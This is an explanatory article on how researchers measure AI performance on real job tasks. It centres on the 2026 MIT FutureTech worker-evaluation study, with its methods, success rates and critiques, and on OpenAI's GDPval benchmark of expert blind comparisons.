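# How well AI does real job tasks: the 2026 MIT FutureTech worker-evaluation study compared with other measures

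## Jobs as lists of tasks, and what a study can measure about them

Research on how artificial intelligence affects work usually proceeds task by task, because a whole job is hard to hand to an AI model. A paralegal, for instance, meets clients, drafts legal documents, manages lawyers' calendars and organizes exhibits for trial. But a researcher can write down a single task from that job, such as summarizing a file of records, give it to a model and look at the result. Since 2023 researchers have tested large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) on job tasks in several different ways, and their percentages can seem to conflict when they measure different things. One of the largest of these studies is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.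 It had workers judge AI answers to tasks from their own occupations.

### How O*NET describes an occupation

Most of this research draws its tasks from the Occupational Information Network, or O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It has about 900 occupation profiles, each with a list of short task statements. The list for *Paralegals and Legal Assistants* has 14 entries. Several involve working with text, such as preparing and editing legal documents, analyzing statutes and decisions, and summarizing records. Others involve people or objects, like meeting clients or organizing exhibits. Some entries combine different kinds of work. The first, for example, includes both preparing affidavits and legal letters and maintaining a paper or computer filing system.

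O*NET's complete *Task Statements* file had 18,838 entries in release 31.0, published in August 2026. Each statement belongs to only one occupation, so if workers in two occupations write reports, the file lists two separate tasks. A task is "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its mean importance rating is at least 3.0, and "supplemental" otherwise.

Much of this information comes from surveys. The US Department of Labor collects data on roughly 200 occupations a year from workers at randomly sampled businesses, who fill in standard questionnaires. The results include ratings of how important, relevant and frequent each task is, and O*NET's *Task Ratings* cover 911 occupations. The ratings are useful because two listed tasks can take up very different amounts of a working year. In Voorhees Center's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, a summary of O*NET data from 2022, paralegals prepare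 affidavits and correspondence several times a day but prepare for trial only somewhat more than once a year. The two tasks have similar importance scores, 86 and 79 out of 100, and a researcher who counts each task once gives them the same weight.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that researchers like O*NET because it lists detailed tasks with importance weights, which let them add tasks up into a figure for an occupation. A common list also lets them join data that different people collected for different purposes. For example, *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) could match records of what people used Claude for with human judgements of what AI might help with, because both already referred to O*NET tasks.

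Few other countries have anything as detailed, so researchers elsewhere often convert the American categories into their own, but not every occupation converts cleanly. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Danish study that had to leave out occupations without a clean match.

### What the lists leave out

O*NET does not record the order in which people do their tasks. Demirer and colleagues show why order matters with the example of a data scientist who defines a business question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI can handle the data, the analysis and the report, it can do these consecutive steps in one run, and the data scientist checks only the finished report. If AI can instead handle the question, the analysis and the presentation, it still does three of the five steps, but a person has to check the output and pick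 up the work after each one, so much of the saving disappears. To test this idea on real occupations, Demirer and colleagues took the order of tasks from a catalogue of business processes that practitioners had documented, and also had a language model put the O*NET tasks in sequence.

Task lists also leave out tacit knowledge, a term *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) uses for judgment, intuition and other skills that people find hard to put into words or rules. For example, a paralegal may know that a certain client plays down every injury, or that one partner wants the bad news in the first line of a memo. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, supplied the best-known estimates of which tasks AI could help with. As Lund and colleagues recall, Eloundou's team conceded that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if a breakdown into tasks misrepresents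 how people do most of the work in an occupation.

New kinds of work reach O*NET late. It surveys 200 occupations a year, so a full round takes more than four years. In *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025) object to the infrequent updates and small samples, and extract tasks from more than 155 million online job ads instead. O*NET's analysts look for new work, but they first put it in a separate file, *Emerging Tasks*, as proposals for future surveys. According to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, release 29.3 added emerging drone-related tasks for 55 occupations. Mertens and colleagues took their task list from release 29.2, so it doesn't include later additions. Some occupations have no entry at all. Lund and colleagues point out that O*NET has no category for data workers, whose labor goes into building AI systems.

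### Four questions about one task

One of a paralegal's tasks is requesting, reviewing and summarizing records. For example, a law firm representing a cyclist after a collision might need a two-page chronology of the injuries from sixty pages of medical notes. Researchers can ask four different questions about this task. The answers below are invented to show how they can diverge.

Researchers call a task "exposed" if AI could in principle help with it. Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as exposed if an LLM tool would cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering the quality. A judge, human or AI, decides this by reading the task statement, and nobody tries the task out. For example, the judge counts summarizing long documents as exposed because it is an obvious use of an LLM. Mertens and colleagues required a time saving of only 10%, because they wanted to include more tasks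 for later testing.

To test whether a model's output is acceptable, somebody has to write a concrete example of the task, including the medical notes, run a model on it and show the result to a person who knows the work. Suppose the model's chronology puts one operation in the wrong month. The paralegal corrects it in a minute and the draft still saves an hour, so the judge who rated the task as exposed to AI was right. But the firm could not have used the chronology without that correction, so the model fails a test that requires output to be usable without edits.

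**Is it as good as a professional's?** Suppose a newer model gets every date right and its chronology is fit to use. An experienced paralegal works from the same notes and writes a chronology that also points out a five-week gap in treatment, which the other side's lawyers will certainly ask about. An expert who compares the two without knowing who wrote which prefers the paralegal's. The model loses the comparison even though its chronology was fit to use. A model can also beat a careless professional with a document that isn't fit to use.

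**Do people use AI for it?** Use doesn't depend only on how good the model is. The firm may forbid its staff to paste medical records into a chatbot, in which case nobody uses the newer model. Or the staff may use the flawed model every day because correcting a draft is quicker than writing one. Records of use also leave some doubt about who the users are. In its June report on the use of Claude, Anthropic (2026) matches each conversation to an occupation that typically performs the task, but acknowledges that it cannot conclusively identify the users' jobs. A request to summarize the medical notes, for example, might come from the cyclist rather than the firm's staff.

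### What a percentage is a percentage of

Each kind of study counts something different, so the same figure has a different meaning in each.

| Measure | What researchers count | What "50%" would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Task descriptions | AI could speed up half of the listed tasks |
| Success rate | AI responses to sampled tasks | Half of the responses were usable without edits |
| Win-or-tie rate | Blind comparisons with a professional's work | The AI's work was as good or better in half of them |
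| Completion rate | Whole projects | Graders would accept half of the projects as finished work |
| Usage share | Recorded AI conversations | Half of the conversations concerned the task or occupation |

A single study can have several possible denominators. Mertens and colleagues began with 18,786 O*NET tasks. They used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to pick out those where an LLM could save at least 10% of the time, which left 11,768, or 62.6%. By July 2026, workers had judged examples of 6,648 of these tasks. Five models answered each example, so there were more than 60,000 judgements in total.

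If half of those responses had been usable, that 50% could mean that half of the models succeeded on every task or that every model succeeded on half of the tasks. If the 6,648 tasks are typical of the 11,768 that AI can address, the figure would also hold for that larger group. It would not hold for all tasks, because the screening removed those where an LLM has little to offer, many of them physical. Counting the removed tasks as failures would lower the figure to about 31%. Even that may be too high, since some of the remaining tasks are only partly text and the models attempted only the part that can be done in text.

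A task's share of AI conversations can change for reasons unrelated to AI's ability to do it. The United States had 376,200 paralegals in 2024, according to O*NET. Even if all of them used AI to summarize records every week, that task might still make up a tiny share of conversations because so many other people use chatbots for other things. Anthropic also uses its usage records to calculate "observed exposure", the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude. Half of the paralegal's 14 tasks could count toward that figure even if all legal work made up only a small share of conversations.

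### Why a share of tasks is not a share of jobs

If ten jobs consist of ten tasks each, an AI system that can do 50 of the 100 tasks might be able to do five of the jobs completely and none of the tasks in the other five. With the same 50% share of tasks, it might instead be able to do half of every job but no job alone.

AI's effect on a job also depends on how closely the job's tasks are connected. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) summarizes a theory by Garicano, Li and Wu, who distinguish weak bundles of tasks from strong ones. AI can take a task out of a weak bundle and leave the worker with a narrower job. In a strong bundle, the tasks support each other and tend to stay with one person. For a paralegal, keeping the law library up to date looks easy to separate from the rest of the work. Investigating the facts of a case and meeting the client seem much harder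 to split up, because each keeps changing what the paralegal needs from the other. Gans and Goldfarb's theoretical model in *O-Ring Automation* (2026) implies that when tasks depend on one another, adding up exposure task by task overstates how much labor AI will displace, because workers can put the time they save into the remaining tasks, which become more valuable.

Automation's effect on a job also depends on which tasks it takes over. Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* describes a comparison by the economist David Autor and Neil Thompson, one of the researchers behind the MIT study. Over the past 40 years, computers could take over routine tasks from both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks were left with decisions and problem-solving, which require specialized training, while inventory clerks were left with counting and weighing, which require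 much less. Autor and Thompson's theory implies that accounting clerks' wages should rise and their jobs become fewer, and that the reverse should happen to inventory clerks. The historical record shows these opposite outcomes, which nobody could have predicted from the number of tasks that computers took over.

### Odds and log-odds

Researchers who study how success changes with task length often express success in log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If a model succeeds on 60 tasks out of 100, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, here 0.41. At a success rate of 50%, the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0. At lower rates, the log-odds are negative.

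Mertens and colleagues use log-odds to fit a simple equation:

log-odds of success = α + β × log₁₀(task length)

Task length is the time a person would need to do the task. If length is measured in hours, α is the log-odds of success on a one-hour task. The length slope, β, is the change in log-odds when a task takes a person ten times as long.

If the slope is −0.5, a number chosen only for illustration, and a model succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks, its log-odds on ten-hour tasks are 0.41 − 0.5 = −0.09. That is a success rate of about 48%, a drop of 12 percentage points. For a model that starts at 95%, the same slope lowers the log-odds from 2.94 to 2.44, and the success rate drops only 3 points, to 92%. A given slope therefore changes the success rate most around the middle of the range and little near the top or bottom, and the predicted rate always stays between 0% and 100%.

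## The MIT FutureTech study: workers judging AI output for their own occupation

Mertens and colleagues studied how often AI produces work that a manager would accept. They turned O*NET's task statements into short written assignments, collected answers from 41 language models and recruited people with experience in each occupation to score them. In the current version, dated July 21, 2026, these evaluators rated 60.0% of the answers as usable without edits. The meaning of that percentage depends on which tasks the team kept, what the models had to produce and who scored the answers.

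### From a task statement to an assignment

The screening that left 11,768 tasks used only the task statements. For each one, GPT-4 estimated how much time a text-only LLM would save an average worker without loss of quality, and chose one of five bands. The team dropped tasks in the lowest band, which was for savings of 10% or less and whose examples included surgery and hands-on equipment repair. GPT-4 also rated what LLMs could do when connected to other software, or when able to handle images and sound, but the team didn't use those ratings to choose tasks.

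GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, then wrote six task instances for each remaining task, each describing one situation in about 150 words. The team told GPT-5 to write at the level of an experienced worker with the education that the occupation normally requires, so an assignment for a manual trade should use plain, practical language.

GPT-5 also checked each assignment it wrote against three conditions. A model had to be able to complete the assignment in text alone, which allows drafting an email but not sending it. The assignment had to contain all the information needed and represent a meaningful part of the O*NET task. For the last condition, the team's instructions give the example of home health aides, who help clients bathe, eat and dress. Writing a procedure for helping clients eat would cover at most 10% of that task, because the work is mainly physical care.

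When an instance failed a check, GPT-5 wrote a new one, up to ten times. The team dropped 232 tasks for which GPT-5 couldn't produce enough valid instances, leaving 11,536 tasks with 69,216 instances.

The 41 models date from June 2023 to August 2025. They include the strongest of that period, such as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as well as small, old ones such as Llama 2 7B. All received the same prompt with default settings, and the prompt was not tuned to any model. It named the occupation and the task and limited responses to 700 words, which kept the reading manageable for the evaluators.

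### Who scored the answers, and on what scale

The team began recruiting evaluators on September 22, 2025 through Prolific, an online platform where people take part in research. Participants had to live in the United States, have an approval rating of at least 75% on Prolific and have worked in the occupation for at least six months. By the April version of the study, the work-experience rule had excluded 21% of people who tried to take part.

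Each participant picked a task from a list for their occupation and read one instance of it. They first had to confirm that they understood the instance and that it was realistic and representative of the task. If they rejected it, they received another. They then read answers from five different models, without being told that AI had written them. At the end they reported whether they had enough information and context to judge, and the team kept only the scores of people who agreed or strongly agreed that they did. Participants also estimated how long the instance would take a person to complete, and the team used these estimates to measure task length.

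The scale runs from 1 to 9. A score of 1 means somebody would have to start from scratch. A score of 7 or higher means a manager could accept the answer without edits, with 7 for minimally sufficient quality, 8 for the quality of an average worker and 9 for better than that. An answer that needs one small correction therefore counts as a failure, just as a useless one does.

The team excluded anyone who failed more than one of the survey's four attention checks. It also removed people who gave nearly the same score to everything, contradicted themselves, spent very little time on the pages or reported implausible task lengths. For the July version, it discarded about 43% of the data and collected it again.

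Some of these rules could also remove honest scores. A person who really thought all five answers were equally good would look much like someone who clicked through the survey without reading. But without the rules, the results would include many scores from people who had barely read the answers.

### What good and bad answers look like

One of the shortest assignments comes from the O*NET task of preparing restaurant checks and takes a person about five minutes. In it, the payment system goes down at 5:45 p.m., and a party of five needs three separate handwritten checks. Appetizers are half price before 6 p.m., and food and alcohol have different tax rates. The manager has waived the price of some nachos, and one guest has a $15 gift card. The guests on the first and third checks are sharing a $12 plate of calamari.

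At half price the calamari costs $6, so each of those two checks should include $3 for it. One model did this and got $59.84 and $9.84. Another put $6 on each check and got $63.08 and $13.08, which overcharges the party by $6.48 in total. The second model got everything else right, including the gift card, the nachos and both tax rates. The evaluator noted factual errors in its answer, and Mertens and colleagues present it as an example of a bad response.

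Most assignments don't have a single correct answer like this. In one, a network administrator has to train 25 office staff to use a new Microsoft login system. The assignment calls for a 60- to 90-minute session with a hands-on exercise, a quick-reference guide and a short quiz. An evaluator found one answer confusing and incomplete. Where the guide should be, it has only a heading and the words "Access Quick Reference Guide". The answer the team presents as good has a timed agenda, specific steps and a plan for people who get locked out. But it doesn't contain the guide or the quiz either. It only recommends giving staff a link to each, so the administrator would still have to write both.

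A third assignment is a weekend roster for a 150-room hotel, with a limit of 760 working hours. The bad answer gives no total to support its claim that the roster meets the limit. The good answer gives a total of 514 hours, which matches its shifts, and includes the required 12 hours of rest between shifts. Since the assignment didn't name the staff, the model made up names such as Rosa and Owen, which a real manager would have to replace before posting the roster. "Usable without edits" therefore means usable in the situation the assignment describes, and the same answer may still need edits in a real workplace.

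### How many answers passed

In the July data, 60.0% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% scored at least 8 and 27.0% scored 9. This means 10.3% scored exactly 7 and 22.7% scored exactly 8, so an answer that passed was much more likely to get the top score of 9 than the minimum passing score of 7.

These figures pool all 41 models, so they don't describe the best AI of 2025 or any single system. Mertens and colleagues also divided the models by size and by age. Size is measured in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The 20 models with more than 100 billion parameters count as large and the other 21 as small. Some companies don't disclose their models' sizes, so part of this division rests on judgement. The division by age separates 25 models from 2025 from 16 released in 2023 and 2024.

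For each group, the team fitted the equation relating the log-odds of success to task length. With task length in minutes, the July estimates for 2025 models are α = 1.157 and β = −0.269. The median assignment in the April data takes two and a half hours. The base-10 logarithm of 150 minutes is 2.18, so the log-odds for an assignment of that length are 1.157 − 0.269 × 2.18 = 0.57, a success rate of 64%. The same calculation for the other groups and quality levels gives the table below.

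| Models | Minimally sufficient or better | Average or better | Superior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 100 billion parameters) | 57% | 46% | 25% |
| Large (over 100 billion) | 65% | 54% | 30% |
| Released 2023–24 | 55% | 44% | 22% |
| Released 2025 | 64% | 54% | 30% |

Large models do better than small ones, and new models do better than old ones, by eight or nine percentage points at the first threshold. Some of the new models are also large, so the team also estimated both effects together. By those estimates, a small model from 2025 succeeds on about 60% of two-and-a-half-hour assignments, roughly the same as a large model from the two years before, at about 59%. A large model from 2025 succeeds on about 67%.

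These are differences between averages. Size, age and task length together explain very little about whether a particular answer passes. The equation combining them has a pseudo-R² of 0.014, where zero would mean it explains nothing. Most of the variation must come from other things, such as the assignment, the particular model and the person who scores the answer.

### The April and July versions

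The team released its first results on April 2, 2026, while it was still collecting data. Those results covered more than 3,000 tasks and more than 17,000 evaluations, MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (IDE) reported at the time. The July version replaces them and is the one to cite, although its title still includes "Preliminary Findings".

| | April 2026 | July 2026 (current) |
|---|---|---|
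| Tasks with evaluations | Over 3,000 | 6,648 |
| Evaluations | 17,205 | 60,845 |
| Models | 41 | 41 |
| Share of data discarded | 34.6% | About 43% |
| All models: minimally sufficient or better | 60% | 60.0% |
| 2025 models, 2.5-hour task: minimally sufficient or better | 63% | 64% |
| 2025 models, 2.5-hour task: average or better | 53% | 54% |
| 2025 models, 2.5-hour task: superior | 28% | 30% |

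The last three rows come from the fitted equations in each version. The July version has more than three times as many evaluations as the April version, but the levels of success barely changed. Several other results did change, including the rates for individual job families and the projections, which extend to 2029 in the April version and 2030 in the July version.

Both versions also include only models released through August 2025, so the study has no evidence about models from 2026. The July version still covers only 58% of the 11,536 tasks in the pool. The team plans to continue until every task has two scored instances.

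### Assignments with all the information included

GPT-5 wrote the assignments, which let the study cover thousands of tasks. Human writers would have been very slow. It also gave the models tidier problems than most workers face. One assignment is to prepare a status presentation on a software project for executives, which takes a person about four hours. The assignment supplies the budget, the schedule, the defect rate, the open risks and the customer's main concern. A real project manager might spend much of that time getting this information from colleagues.

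In the same assignment, the model must explain why a project-tracking system shows the work as 65% complete while the finance department shows 58%. A project manager would open both systems to find out, but the model can only suggest a plausible reason. The evaluator can't know whether that reason is right, because there is no real project. The model is also supposed to produce 10 to 12 slides, but the models in the study could return only text.

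Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that their design limits how well they can represent work in which people open and edit files, navigate software or go back and forth with others. They reply that they kept only instances that an experienced worker considered realistic and representative. That check catches assignments that no real worker would get, but it's less useful for noticing what is missing, since a project manager can recognize the situation without thinking about the morning it took to collect the figures.

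Some assignments also have the model describe the work instead of doing it. For the O*NET task of helping students outside class, the model must outline how it would run a 30-minute video call with a student whose literature essay is due the next day. The actual task is to help the student, who may not understand the first explanation or may start crying, and even an excellent outline doesn't do that. GPT-5 had instructions to mark down assignments that only plan a task, but this one passed.

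GPT-5 was also one of the models that answered the assignments. It may have found problems set out in its own style easier to work with than the hurried emails people write to their staff, and other LLMs may have too. The size of this effect is hard to guess.

Other parts of the design put the models at a disadvantage. Each model had one attempt, with no feedback from the evaluator and no spreadsheet for its calculations. A user who saw the restaurant check with the double-charged calamari could point out the mistake and probably get a correct bill seconds later. The 700-word limit also leaves little room for the longer assignments. One, which takes a person about a week, is to design a nine-month leadership program with a budget, selection criteria, a curriculum and a plan for measuring results.

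The most detailed published criticism of the study is *Rising Tides*, a blog post by a self-described layperson who drafted it with help from AI. *Rising Tides* argues that part of the dataset reflects forecasts, because GPT-4 was told to consider technology that might be on sale within 12 to 24 months when it screened the tasks. This is true of the list of tasks but not of the success rates, because the models still had to produce an answer to every assignment. If GPT-4 was too optimistic and let in tasks that LLMs couldn't yet do, those tasks would lower the measured success rate.

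### One evaluator for each assignment

One person scored all five answers to each assignment, which helps with comparisons between models because a strict evaluator is strict with all five. But nobody else scored the same answers, so nobody can calculate how often two experienced workers would agree about an answer. Each task had at most two instances, so the verdict on a task depends on one or two people.

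This has little effect on the pooled rate because the July data come from about 12,000 people, whose individual strictness and generosity largely cancel out. Even if each person gave all five answers the same verdict, the margin of error on the 60.0% would be less than one percentage point either way. The effect is much larger for smaller groups. In April, the Legal job family had 250 scored answers, which means about 50 assignments and at most 50 evaluators.

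A large sample can't correct an error that most evaluators share, such as a tendency to be impressed by neat headings and confident prose. The team ran several checks on the quality of the scoring:

- Until early February 2026, participants saw the five answers in a fixed order, and after that in random order. For a two-and-a-half-hour assignment, the two sets of data imply success rates of about 60% and 61%.
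- About 41% of the July evaluations came from people who had failed one of the four attention checks. Their success rates are also nearly the same as those of people who passed all four, 61% against 60% at that length.
- For some occupations, the team could directly verify that participants had done the job. It found no meaningful differences between their responses and those of the other participants.

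The attention-check results contain one sign of careless scoring. Newer models do better with both groups, but the improvement per year of release date is 0.41 in log-odds among people who passed every check and only 0.34 among those who failed one. A gap like this would be expected if some people in the second group scored partly at random, and it suggests that the pooled data slightly understate the differences between models.

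*Rising Tides* raises another possibility, that evaluators got tired or became more lenient when judging long tasks. Tiredness seems unlikely to explain much. There were about 12,200 scored assignments and almost as many participants, so nearly everyone scored just one, and the answers had the same word limit however long the task. Leniency is harder to rule out. Someone who thinks a leadership program takes a week to design may be forgiving of a version that fits on two pages. If so, the success rates for long tasks are too high, and success falls more steeply with task length than it appears to.

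### Who takes part in an online survey

Recruiting online let the team reach hundreds of occupations, but some workers are much easier to find on Prolific than others. In April, the occupations in the sample had a median wage of $29 an hour, against $33 for the full target list, and required slightly less experience. Blue-collar occupations and those that need a postgraduate degree were slightly underrepresented. Mertens and colleagues think it plausible that occupations that are hard to survey are also hard to automate. If so, adding the missing occupations would lower the success rate.

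Six months of experience is also a low requirement for some jobs. It may be enough to judge a restaurant check, but a lawyer six months out of law school might miss a weakness that a partner would spot immediately. Most participants may have far more experience than the minimum, and controlling for education, income and expertise barely changes the team's estimate of how success varies with task length. But those controls only compare participants with one another, so they can't show how partners who never sign up for online surveys would have scored the answers.

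The participants may also have guessed that they were reading AI output. As *Rising Tides* points out, Prolific advertises itself to AI developers as a way of collecting data, so its regular users have probably rated chatbots before. Five neatly formatted answers to the same question would be another clue. Guessing this could have lowered the scores, because some people mark AI down on principle, or raised them, because others might hold AI to a lower standard than a colleague.

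### A hypothetical manager's approval

A score of 7 or more means the evaluator thinks a manager would accept the output, but the evaluator usually isn't that manager and has nothing to lose. The person who approves a safety notice or a tax calculation at work is responsible for any errors in it, and might well ask for changes to a document that an online evaluator considers sufficient. The evaluator may also overlook an error that would come to light in use. In the restaurant example, someone has to redo the arithmetic to notice that the calamari is on the bill twice.

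The post *Rising Tides* argues that the time saving disappears if a professional has to verify every "minimally sufficient" legal brief or engineering calculation. That goes too far as a general claim, since checking a document often takes much less time than writing one. But the success rate does leave out the time spent checking. A manager who receives ten answers, of which six are usable, doesn't know which six. The value of those six depends on how quickly somebody can find the other four, which the study doesn't measure.

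Mertens and colleagues warn against reading the success rate as the share of tasks that firms could or should automate today. Their sample is incomplete, and their assignments supply information that, in practice, may be expensive or difficult to bring together, or subject to legal restrictions. They also do not assess whether automating a task would be profitable. The last steps of fitting AI into a company's own systems can be costly, especially for small firms.

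### How the team and the press presented the findings

Early coverage drew very different lessons from the April results. In *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks*, an article for Fortune, Bove (2026) compared the models to "a disenchanted intern" who meets the minimum and needs a human to refine the work. The headline described AI as still just "minimally sufficient" most of the time. This treats the passing threshold as a typical score. The success rate counts every answer scored 7, 8 or 9, and in the July data fewer than one in five passing answers scored only 7.

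Bove also gave the number of tasks as more than 11,000, but that was the size of the pool, and workers had judged answers to just over 3,000 of them. The article reported that the chance of a superior score never exceeded 50% however much time the AI model had. But the time was how long a person would need for the task, and the study didn't vary how long the models could work.

According to Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative*, the research showed that AI will change how people work without replacing them en masse. But the study has no employment data, and a high success rate on separate tasks is compatible with either outcome. Axios also reported that AI models could complete about 50% of text-based tasks in 2024 and 65% in 2025. Those were the April estimates for frontier models on tasks that take a person three to four hours, not all text-based tasks, and the same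 models did better on shorter tasks.

ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026) said the research suggested "a slower shift" that gives workers more time to adapt. What Mertens and colleagues wrote partly supports this. They contrast "crashing waves", in which AI suddenly becomes able to do a narrow set of tasks, with a "rising tide", in which it improves steadily at many tasks at once. They found mostly a rising tide, and they think this may give workers more warning. But they also state that it doesn't mean AI is improving slowly, and that gradual change "is not inherently protective".

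MIT FutureTech encouraged strong readings of the study. Four days after the first release, its *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) announced results that the paper's title described as preliminary. The prior view came largely from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which had found evidence that AI can go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within a few years. METR had mainly tested research and software tasks with clear right and wrong answers. The MIT assignments differ in kind, so METR could be right about software while the MIT team is right about office work more broadly. The body of the announcement was more careful than its headline, describing "crashing waves", or rapid jumps of this kind, as "the exception, not the rule".

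*Rising Tides* objects to an enthusiastic reading of the study by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who writes a newsletter on AI research. Clark expected "a general rising tide of automation appearing in most places". The post replies that the study covers only text-based tasks that passed a screening, judged against a low bar, and that its researchers expect near-perfect performance to take years. The objection to "most places" is fair, because the screening removed more than a third of O*NET's tasks before any testing. The low bar weakens Clark's reading less than the post suggests, because newer models also did better at the average and superior levels.

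MIT's own business school summarized the July version more carefully. In *How will AI automation hit*, Murray quotes Mertens's warning against treating success rates as shares of automatable tasks, and explains that the projections are an upper bound. But one of the highlighted points at the top is that AI can already complete 50% to 75% of text-based tasks without edits, when the study measured the share of answers that passed. Murray also gives a success rate of more than 70% for installation, maintenance and repair, which seems to come from the April version's 72.5%. In the July version, which had more evaluations, the rate was 69.0%.

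## GDPval: experts comparing AI work with a professional's

The MIT evaluators judged each answer against their own idea of what a manager would accept. Graders in GDPval, a test OpenAI released in September 2025, have a more concrete standard because they can compare the AI's work with a professional's work on the same task. They decide which is better without knowing which is which. The name refers to gross domestic product (GDP) because OpenAI took the tasks from the industries that contribute most to it.

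### Real requests, with files attached

One GDPval task comes from a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii. The club lets new and prospective members stay on the property while they buy or build a home, and the concierge needs a written procedure for booking these stays. The request includes two Word documents, one with the steps and one with screenshots. The procedure has to be a branded PDF that is easy to follow on paper and on screen. In the MIT study, a model could have written only the text of this procedure.

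*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. To choose them, OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it looked for the five mainly digital occupations whose workers earn the most in total. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labeled every O*NET task in an occupation as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total, weighted by O*NET's ratings of importance, relevance and frequency.

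The full list of occupations, in OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), includes lawyers, accountants and software developers, but also registered nurses, recreation workers and police supervisors. For these occupations, GDPval covers only the part of the job that produces a file. A nursing task might be to write a care plan, so a good score in nursing doesn't measure the ability to look after the patient.

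OpenAI hired professionals to write tasks based on their own work. Applicants needed at least four years of experience, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten. Those it hired had 14 years of experience on average. Each writer supplied a request and a deliverable, meaning the finished work. Other professionals reviewed every task at least three times, and the writers revised it after each round. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI has published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five for each occupation, and its reported results come from this "gold subset".

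About two-thirds of the tasks come with at least one reference file, and some have dozens. The paper's headline figure for task length is an average of seven hours of professional work. The mean for the gold subset is higher, at 9.5 hours, because a few tasks are very long. The median is five hours, compared with 2.75 hours in the July data from MIT.

GDPval gains this realism by covering fewer tasks. Its 220 public tasks touch on 208 (14%) of the 1,470 tasks that O*NET lists for the 44 occupations. The MIT study covers about 32 times as many O*NET tasks, but it uses invented situations.

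### More than an hour for each comparison

The graders work in the same occupation as the person who wrote the task. They read the request and the reference files, rank two or more unlabeled deliverables and explain their choice. A comparison takes more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, so each model received nine verdicts per task and 1,980 in total.

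The graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from an AI. OpenAI removed model names from the files but did not change their style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Agreement between two graders who compared the same pair of deliverables was 71%. Each verdict counts as 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the difference between the two verdicts, so a tie and a win count as half agreement. Two graders who each picked a winner at random would score 50%. The graders did clearly better than that, but experienced professionals still often disagree about which deliverable is better, so a single verdict is weak evidence.

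Averaging many verdicts removes most of this noise. The small number of tasks limits precision more. Even if graders agreed perfectly, a score near 50% on 220 tasks would have a margin of error of up to about seven percentage points. A score for one sector depends on only 20 or 25 tasks.

The professional also had an advantage over the model. The same person wrote the request and produced the deliverable used for comparison, so they knew exactly what the request was supposed to produce. The model saw the request for the first time and couldn't ask questions about it.

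Because expert grading is slow and expensive, OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the human graders 66% of the time, five percentage points less than they agreed with each other. Agreement was lower for OpenAI's more capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect with earlier evidence that language models tend to favor their own output. The automated grader also can't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, for example because it has no internet access or can't run the programming language involved. OpenAI lets other people use the grader but recommends human experts.

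### The results in 2025

Claude Opus 4.1, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, had the highest win-or-tie rate of the seven models, at 47.6%, so graders preferred the professional's work slightly more than half the time. GPT-5 had about 39%. Two older OpenAI models designed to reason at length before answering, o3 and o4-mini, had about 35% and 29%, and GPT-4o came last with about 12.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 finished between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

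Some of these figures come from the paper's cost analysis, which defines a win as a deliverable rated better than the professional's. But the figures must include ties, because CoinGeek reported that GPT-5 won or drew in 38.8% of tasks, and TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gave 12.4% for GPT-4o. In one sentence, the paper also puts the models ahead or level in "just over half" of the tasks, but OpenAI's announcement gives "just under half" for Claude, which fits the 47.6%.

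A win-or-tie rate of 50% is a little short of parity. Suppose two equally good professionals competed and graders called 10% of the comparisons a tie. Each would win 45% and so have a win-or-tie rate of 55%. The more often graders declare ties, the further above 50% a model's rate has to be for its work to be as good as the professional's.

Claude did best in eight of the nine sectors, according to TechRadar. It also did best on every kind of file except plain text, where GPT-5 led. Graders liked the look of Claude's documents and slides, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Some of the difference between file types may be due to differences between jobs, since the occupations that deliver plain text aren't the ones that deliver slides.

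### Why models lost, and how badly

Graders had to justify their choices, so OpenAI could categorize their reasons. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't fully follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok often left out promised files, ignored the reference data or used the wrong format. GPT-5 had the fewest problems with instructions and lost mainly because of formatting. All the models sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

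OpenAI also asked a second group of experts to rate how serious GPT-5's failures were on the tasks where it had lost to the professional. The most common rating was that GPT-5's work was acceptable and usable, but the professional's was stronger. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", which covers things like a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In another 23%, the new expert, unlike the original grader, thought GPT-5's work was better.

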